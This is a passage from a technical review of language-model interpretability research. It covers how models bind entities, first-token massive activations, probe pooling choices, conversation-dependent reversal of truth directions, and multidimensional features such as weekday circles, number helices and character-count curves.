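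They copied the vector at the last token of the source text into the same position in the original. If this vector encodes the place in the list ("second pair"), the model should answer "jam". If it encodes the person in the question ("Ann"), the model should answer "ale", and if it points directly to the answer, the model should answer "pie".

The models used all three mechanisms. When the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was given a list of 20 groups, a group's place in the list determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. The other two mechanisms were stronger there, and the remaining answers tended to come from neighbouring places. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A combination of all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the models' predicted probabilities.

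*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) extends the analysis of binding beyond pairs to texts with several relations, and finds that models combine one index for the entity with another for the relation.

### The current character and the previous one

A vector that describes two people at once may use a different direction for the same trait in each person. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested this in Qwen3-32B with 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters. Each character had one of 15 traits, such as brave or patient, and was described in exactly four sentences. At each full stop, they saved the activation after layer 45 of 64.

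An ordinary probe would learn a single vector for "brave". This probe instead learned four sets of trait vectors, called slots, and weights that determined which set to use for each character at each position. The slots had no preassigned meanings. During training, one slot learned to predict the trait of the character currently being described, and another the trait of the character before. The probe identified the current trait almost perfectly and the previous one with high accuracy, but did worse on characters further back, except for the first in the list.

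The weights of these two slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so "this character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" have largely different probe vectors. Traits with similar vectors in one slot also did not necessarily have similar vectors in the other, so rotating one slot's vectors can't produce the other's.

The same sentiment direction worked at both adjectives and commas, but the direction for a character's trait changed when the text moved on to the next character. A probe trained only on the current character would therefore miss much of the information about the previous one.

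The model also used the slots differently. It relied on the previous-character slot to tell who came after Alice, or whether two neighbouring characters had conflicting traits. It used only the current-character slot at the earlier tokens to tell whether anyone in the story was tall, although the later tokens also contained the answer. This might explain why many models had trouble with "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", which forces two bindings onto the same token. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled such sentences correctly, so newer models may have a better mechanism.

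### Very large values at the first token

Some vectors look unusual for reasons that have little to do with the text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few coordinates at a few token positions have values thousands of times larger than is typical. In LLaMA-2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The large values were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and occurred only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA-2-13B, they occurred only at the first token. Some other models also had them at commas and words such as "and" or "of".

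These massive values differ from outlier coordinates, which are large at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found no overlap between the two in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The massive values appear suddenly in an early layer and stay almost constant until the last few layers. In LLaMA-2-7B, they stay nearly constant from layer 2 to layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the affected vectors keep a stable direction after the layer where the massive values appear.

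The model needs these values but doesn't use them to store information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA-2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their average over many texts left accuracy unchanged. Later tokens give most of their attention to the positions with massive values, and Sun and colleagues argue that this lets attention heads add a constant to their output.

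The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), attention therefore applies the same linear map to the first token in every text, which pushes it towards the direction that triggers massive values, almost regardless of which token it is. In LLaMA-2-7B, 99.65% of the vocabulary produced massive values when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can have a similar effect because many heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single input coordinate of one MLP, and argues that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models.

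Massive values can badly distort averages over positions. Suppose coordinate 1415 is 2,600 at the first token and 0.2 everywhere else. Its average is 52.2 for a text of 50 tokens and 26.2 for a text of 100. If the French texts in a dataset have 50 tokens and the English ones have 100, the difference in means has a component of 26 along this coordinate, which comes only from the difference in length. Leaving out the first token removes this error, though with some models it is also necessary to leave out certain punctuation marks.

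Massive values also make the rest of the vector very small in the input to later sublayers. A vector with 4,096 coordinates and values of 2,600 and 1,500 in two of them has a root mean square of about 47. Normalisation divides by this number, so an ordinary value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. This is compatible with the finding that models store sentiment and truth at punctuation, because not every punctuation mark has massive values. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model in the truth experiments has them only at the first token, so its full stops can represent the statement.

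### Last token, average or maximum

A classifier for a whole text has to turn many readings into one. It can take the reading at the last token, the average or the maximum. Three texts of five tokens show how much this matters:

| Text | Readings | Last | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 8 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 1, 6 | 6 | 1.4 | 6 |

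Each method ranks a different text highest. Text A could be an English sentence with one French word, B a passage in a slightly formal style, and C a review whose verdict becomes clear only at the end. The maximum suits properties of single tokens, the average suits weak signals spread over the whole text, and the last token suits properties that the model has summarised by the end.

In a longer text, a single high reading raises the average less, but noise is more likely to produce a high maximum. If text A had 100 tokens and still only one reading of 8, its average would fall to 0.08, while its maximum would stay at 8. If irrelevant readings vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a cutoff of 3 on the maximum gives a false alarm in about 1% of texts with 10 tokens and 74% of texts with 1,000.

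The average has a convenient mathematical property. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} w \cdot h_i = w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} h_i\right)$$

so it makes no difference whether we average the readings or read the averaged activation. The maximum has no such property. The definition of linear representation from Lee and colleagues can therefore apply to an averaged activation, but a classifier that takes the maximum isn't a linear readout of the text, even if each of its readings is linear.

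The first token can distort both the average and the maximum of a probe's scores. A probe with a weight of just 0.01 on coordinate 1415 would score an extra 26 on that token, which would add 0.26 to the average over 100 tokens and would probably make the first token's score the maximum in every text. Excluding the first token is safer, but excluding all punctuation would also discard the sentiment information that models store at commas.

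### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A linear probe can give opposite readings for the same answer to the same question at different points in a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They added either "Yes" or "No" to questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and saved the activation at that answer token. They then trained a logistic regression on these activations to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

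They first told the model it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of deliberately wrong answers. The probe's readings reversed on new questions, so the probe may have detected the expected answer instead of the true one. For the main experiments, they included opposite-day prompts, labelled by what was actually true, in the training data.

This better-trained probe still failed when Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations from other sources to Gemma. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. They subtracted the probe's reading for the incorrect answer from its reading for the correct one and added up the results. This margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic.

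The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows its accuracy on each set of questions:

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| general facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| the model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

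The researchers count the model as correct when it denies having conscious experiences. That is open to dispute, so the chakras conversation is the clearer test.

The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma than in the largest model, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change.

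Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. If so, the direction may have kept one meaning, such as "true according to the current speaker", which usually agrees with "true" in short prompts. The experiment can't distinguish this from the direction's meaning changing. Either way, a lie detector trained on short prompts would give wrong results later in such a conversation.

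The effect of steering can also reverse. In a separate experiment, the researchers fitted a direction at the token just before the answer and added it to the activations there. Without a conversation, this made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, it made "No" more likely on questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation, its effect on questions about consciousness was much the same as without a conversation. Because this direction came from a different position, the result doesn't show whether the model uses the factuality direction at the answer token.

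## Evidence that some features need more than one dimension

Even at a single layer and token position, a feature may not have a single direction. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, which can't fit on a straight line without separating the last day from the first. A model needs at least two dimensions if it represents every day as next to both the day before and the day after.

### Irreducible features

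Any two unrelated features span a plane, so a plot with two axes doesn't prove that a feature is two-dimensional. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define which features need several dimensions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They treat a feature as a function that gives a vector for every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates splits that vector into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Otherwise it is irreducible. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so they count as two features. Dog breeds could split the second way, with a separate direction for each breed and only one active at a time.

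A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates aren't independent and are both nonzero almost everywhere. For example, if a point on the unit circle has a first coordinate of 1, its second coordinate must be 0. Rotating the axes doesn't change either property, since it gives the same circle.

Real activations rarely fit the definition exactly. Under a strict reading, even seven isolated points are reducible, because a line through any two of them counts as a lower-dimensional part. Engels and colleagues therefore use two scores. The first measures how much information each part gives about the other, using the rotation that minimizes that information. The second is the largest share of the points that fits in a thin band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

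Superposition still works with multidimensional features. The researchers prove that the number of nearly perpendicular low-dimensional subspaces can grow exponentially with d_model, although the exponent they can guarantee shrinks with the square of the number of dimensions per feature.

### Two days after Saturday

Place Monday at angle 0 on a circle and each later day another 51.4 degrees around, which is a seventh of a turn. Saturday is then at 257.1 degrees, or $(-0.22, -0.97)$. Moving two days ahead is a rotation by 102.9 degrees, and the same matrix works for every day:

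$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.22 & -0.97 \\ 0.97 & -0.22 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -0.22 \\ -0.97 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The result is Monday.

If one coordinate represents the days of the week, running from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, adding 2 takes Saturday to 7, which isn't a day. Placing the days differently on the line doesn't help. A map $x \mapsto ax + b$ that sends seven different points onto the same seven points must keep the two outermost points outermost, so it either leaves every point in place or flips the line around. Applying either map twice returns every day to where it started, but moving two days ahead twice should take Saturday to Wednesday.

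This rules out only linear maps. An MLP could subtract 7 from any result above 6. The whole task isn't linear on a circle either, because the number of days comes from the prompt, and rotating by the right amount requires multiplying the day's coordinates by the number's. A circle makes this arithmetic convenient, but that doesn't prove that a model must use one.

### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

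Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search for irreducible features. An SAE with only two latents for a circle would need both for almost every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A larger SAE instead learns many decoder vectors spread around the circle, and neighbouring ones have high cosine similarity. The researchers therefore grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their main directions of variation.

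The researchers sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups and inspected about half of the groups. One group showed weekdays in order around a circle, another showed months, and a third showed years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, of the 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the researchers looked at about 2,000 groups and found weekdays and months again, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible. Mistral's circles also had "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

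To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers wrote 49 weekday prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts for months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

The intervention changed the activation at the starting day's token. The researchers trained a linear probe to find the plane in which the activations best matched points on a circle. They then set the activation's position in that plane to the point for a different day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the models' output toward the new day's answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt with that day, and usually more than copying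 the five main directions of variation. Everything outside the plane was the same for every day, so the position in the plane was enough to specify the day.

Another experiment moved the point representing the day off the circle in layer 5 of Mistral, and found that the model's answer depended on the point's angle. The same result would occur if later layers compared the point with seven separate vectors, one per day, and picked the best match. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Mistral represents the day in a plane, but not that it rotates the point within that plane.

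The SAE's plane carried over between layers better than the probe's. At layer 8, the probe's plane made Mistral score the new answer 2.58 higher than the old one on average, and the SAE's plane made it score 2.01 higher. At layer 6, the same probe plane had almost no effect, while the same SAE plane still gave a difference of 2.32.

### Helices for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found several circles at once in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation at a number $a$ as a linear map of

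$$\Big(a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}, \dots\Big), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

With one period, this representation of a number is a helix, which goes around a circle while it moves along a line. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit. For 38 + 45, the angles are 288 and 180 degrees, which add up to a full turn plus 108 degrees, the angle for 3, which is the last digit of 83.

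To test the fit, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix for the original one, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. They compared this with copying the real activation and with two other nine-dimensional approximations:

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Main directions (PCA) | Polynomial |
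|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

The helix works best for addition and subtraction, but for other tasks GPT-J evidently uses structure that the helix leaves out. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it would fit any arrangement of the numbers.

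At the last token, the activation resembles a helix for the answer $a + b$. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J seem to build this helix from the helices for the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the MLPs do this, so their claim that the model adds angles is still partly a conjecture.

The helix may also be more than one feature. For numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 99, whether a number is odd or even is independent of its remainder after division by 5. The parts of the helix that represent these two properties, taken alone, would therefore be separate features under Engels and colleagues' definition.

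### A curve for counting characters

A quantity that isn't cyclic can also occupy several dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it must compute the number of characters in the current line and compare it with the length of earlier lines.

The character count appears to need more than one dimension, although a linear probe after layer 1 predicts it with an $R^2$ of 0.985. When researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Removing this six-dimensional subspace hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing only the part of the activation in the subspace with the average for another count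 changed whether the model broke the line.

One reason for the extra dimensions is that they make nearby values easier to tell apart. If 150 values were evenly spaced points on a ray, the last would have to be much farther from the origin than the first, and normalisation would squeeze the distant points together. A curve can keep the points apart at similar distances from the origin.

The other reason is that attention compares vectors by dot product. Suppose the model had one coordinate for the count and one for the line width. With 45 characters written, the product would be 2,250 for a width of 50 and 4,500 for a width of 100, so a head would respond more strongly when more room was left on the line. If the two quantities lie on curves instead, a head can rotate one curve so that it aligns with the other at a chosen difference. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. In the residual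 stream, the probe vectors for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After one head applies its query and key matrices, the cosine is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads use different offsets, because one head would confuse, say, 5 remaining characters with 17.

About 90% of the way through the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with little curvature. A linear boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't, and a single direction predicts line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

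### Why a simple quantity bends

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a general account of such curves. It defines a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as years on a timeline or hues on a colour wheel. If each value has its own direction, and the mapping from values to directions and its inverse are both continuous, the representation has the same basic shape as the feature, so a timeline becomes a curve and a colour wheel becomes a loop.

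They explain the bending by what later layers can compute with a linear readout. Suppose a neuron should respond most to values $z$ near 50. A linear function of $z$ can only rise or fall steadily. If the activation also contains $z^2$, then

$$-(z - 50)^2 = -z^2 + 100z - 2500$$

is a linear function of the two coordinates $z$ and $z^2$, and it peaks at 50. The price is that the values now lie on a parabola instead of a line. More complicated functions of $z$ need more dimensions.

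Modell and colleagues' main theorem is that if the cosine similarity between nearby values depends only on how far apart they are, then lengths along the curve are proportional to distances in the feature, even where the straight-line distance is misleading. In the GPT-2 activations for twentieth-century years, the order along the curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with the true order. They also plotted Mistral's weekdays and months in three dimensions instead of two, and found that the "circles" weave up and down through the third.

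### Steering along the curve

A steering vector moves an activation in a straight line, which can leave a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two paths at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each answer, such as all prompts whose answer is Wednesday, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or straight across. At each step they measured how far the model's output probabilities were from those it gives without intervention. Lower values mean more natural outputs:

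| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The model's most likely answer moved through the intermediate values along the curve but tended to jump along the straight path. Near the middle of the straight path, an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any day or month. When the researchers instead searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, the resulting path followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, though the match was only moderate for ages.

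Both paths end at the same activation, so the result concerns intermediate strengths and isn't evidence against using a difference in means to turn Monday into Thursday. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with predictions that follow a normal distribution. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the distribution much too wide when its mean reached 500, whereas steering along the curve roughly preserved its shape. *Curveball Steering* (2026) also finds that curved paths steer behaviours better than straight ones, with a larger improvement on datasets whose activations curve more.

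### Three departures from a single direction

Lee and colleagues list circles, spirals and a magnitude-based code as counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, though some of these contradict more of the hypothesis than others.

A feature can have several dimensions and still be linear. Chris Olah of Anthropic made this point in a July 2024 note replying to an early version of the circles paper. In his view, a representation is linear if the vectors of different features add up and a feature's vector grows with its strength, and neither condition limits a feature to one dimension. Engels and colleagues accept this point. Their title now includes the phrase "one-dimensionally linear", and they describe their features as linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

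The values that occur may also form a curved set inside that subspace, which is a separate property from irreducibility. A model's probabilities for three possible answers could fill a flat triangle, which is irreducible but not curved. Weekdays arranged on a circle are both irreducible and curved. A linear map can still recover a circle's two coordinates, although the angle isn't a linear function of them.

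The third case is a representation that no linear map can decode. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network, to memorise and repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks stored the token for each position at a different magnitude instead of in a different direction, like the layers of an onion.

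A toy version has two tokens, $t_1$ and $t_2$, each equal to 1 or $-1$, and stores them in one number:

$$h = t_1 + 0.5\,t_2$$

The sign of $h$ gives the first token. But the second token alternates between $-1$ and $1$ as $h$ increases through its four possible values, $-1.5$, $-0.5$, $0.5$ and $1.5$, so no single threshold on $h$ can determine it. To recover the second token, a network has to read the first, subtract it from $h$, and then read what is left. Garg and colleagues' distinction between linear representation and linear accessibility matters here because the sum is linear, but the second token can't be read from it linearly.

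These networks were GRUs, which have to keep the whole sequence in one vector, whereas a transformer's attention can go back to each token's own position. Normalisation also removes the overall length of the vectors that a transformer's sublayers read, though it preserves the relative sizes of different components. Only the GRUs with 48 or 64 hidden units relied entirely on the onion code. Those with 128 or more learned a separate linear subspace for each position, although their representations were also compatible with the onion mechanism. The result shows that such codes can arise in training, but it is weak evidence that language models use them.

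### What one-dimensional methods find on a circle

Suppose a model represents the weekdays exactly on the circle described earlier, and we train a linear probe to predict the day's number from 0 to 6. Least squares gives:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Probe's prediction | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

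Every day can be identified perfectly from its position in the plane, but the probe has found only one axis of the circle. The probe's $R^2$ of 0.66 makes it look as though the model represents the feature poorly.

Ablating one axis doesn't remove the feature either. If we set the first coordinate to zero, the second still takes a different value for each day. Removing the weekday requires projecting out the whole plane, using two perpendicular unit vectors:

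$$h - (u_1 \cdot h)\,u_1 - (u_2 \cdot h)\,u_2$$

A steering vector works only over a short distance. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is $(-0.38, 0.78)$. Adding it to Monday twice gives a point whose nearest day is Wednesday, which is correct. Adding it three times should give Thursday but still gives Wednesday, and so does adding it a hundred times, because the point's angle never passes 116 degrees, which is closer to Wednesday at 103 than to Thursday at 154.

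When Engels and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with ten latents on points from a single circle, the decoder vectors spread out around the circle, and only some of the latents were active for each point. No set of positions on the circle is the right one, so feature splitting is unavoidable here. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten latents cover the curve for character counts, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Two or three latents at a time are enough to reconstruct the 150 average activations well. The latents are useful for finding the curve, and Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with probes until they had looked at the latents. But a list of the ten latents doesn't show that they belong together or what order they go in.

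### Which results about single directions survive

Features with two values are the safest to treat as directions. The average activations for French and English text, or for true and false statements, are two points, and two points always lie on a line. Experiments that read or steer such features therefore don't depend on whether the values of other features lie on a curve, so we can't infer from their success how a model represents a feature with many values.

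The probe results for quantities such as latitudes and dates still show that a linear readout can recover them. But an $R^2$ near 0.9 doesn't show that the values lie along a line, since the character count reached 0.985 on a curve in six dimensions. Gurnee and Tegmark's comparison with MLP probes doesn't rule out a curve either, because a linear probe can already read position from a curve that moves steadily in one direction.

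A larger subspace is also one more reason why ablating a direction may leave the output unchanged even though the model uses the feature.

It is unclear how common irreducible features are. Nearly all the convincing examples involve calendars, numbers or positions, for which researchers knew in advance what shape to expect. Engels and colleagues found few others. They suggest that most irreducible features may have more than two dimensions, that their clustering may miss some, or that there may not be many.
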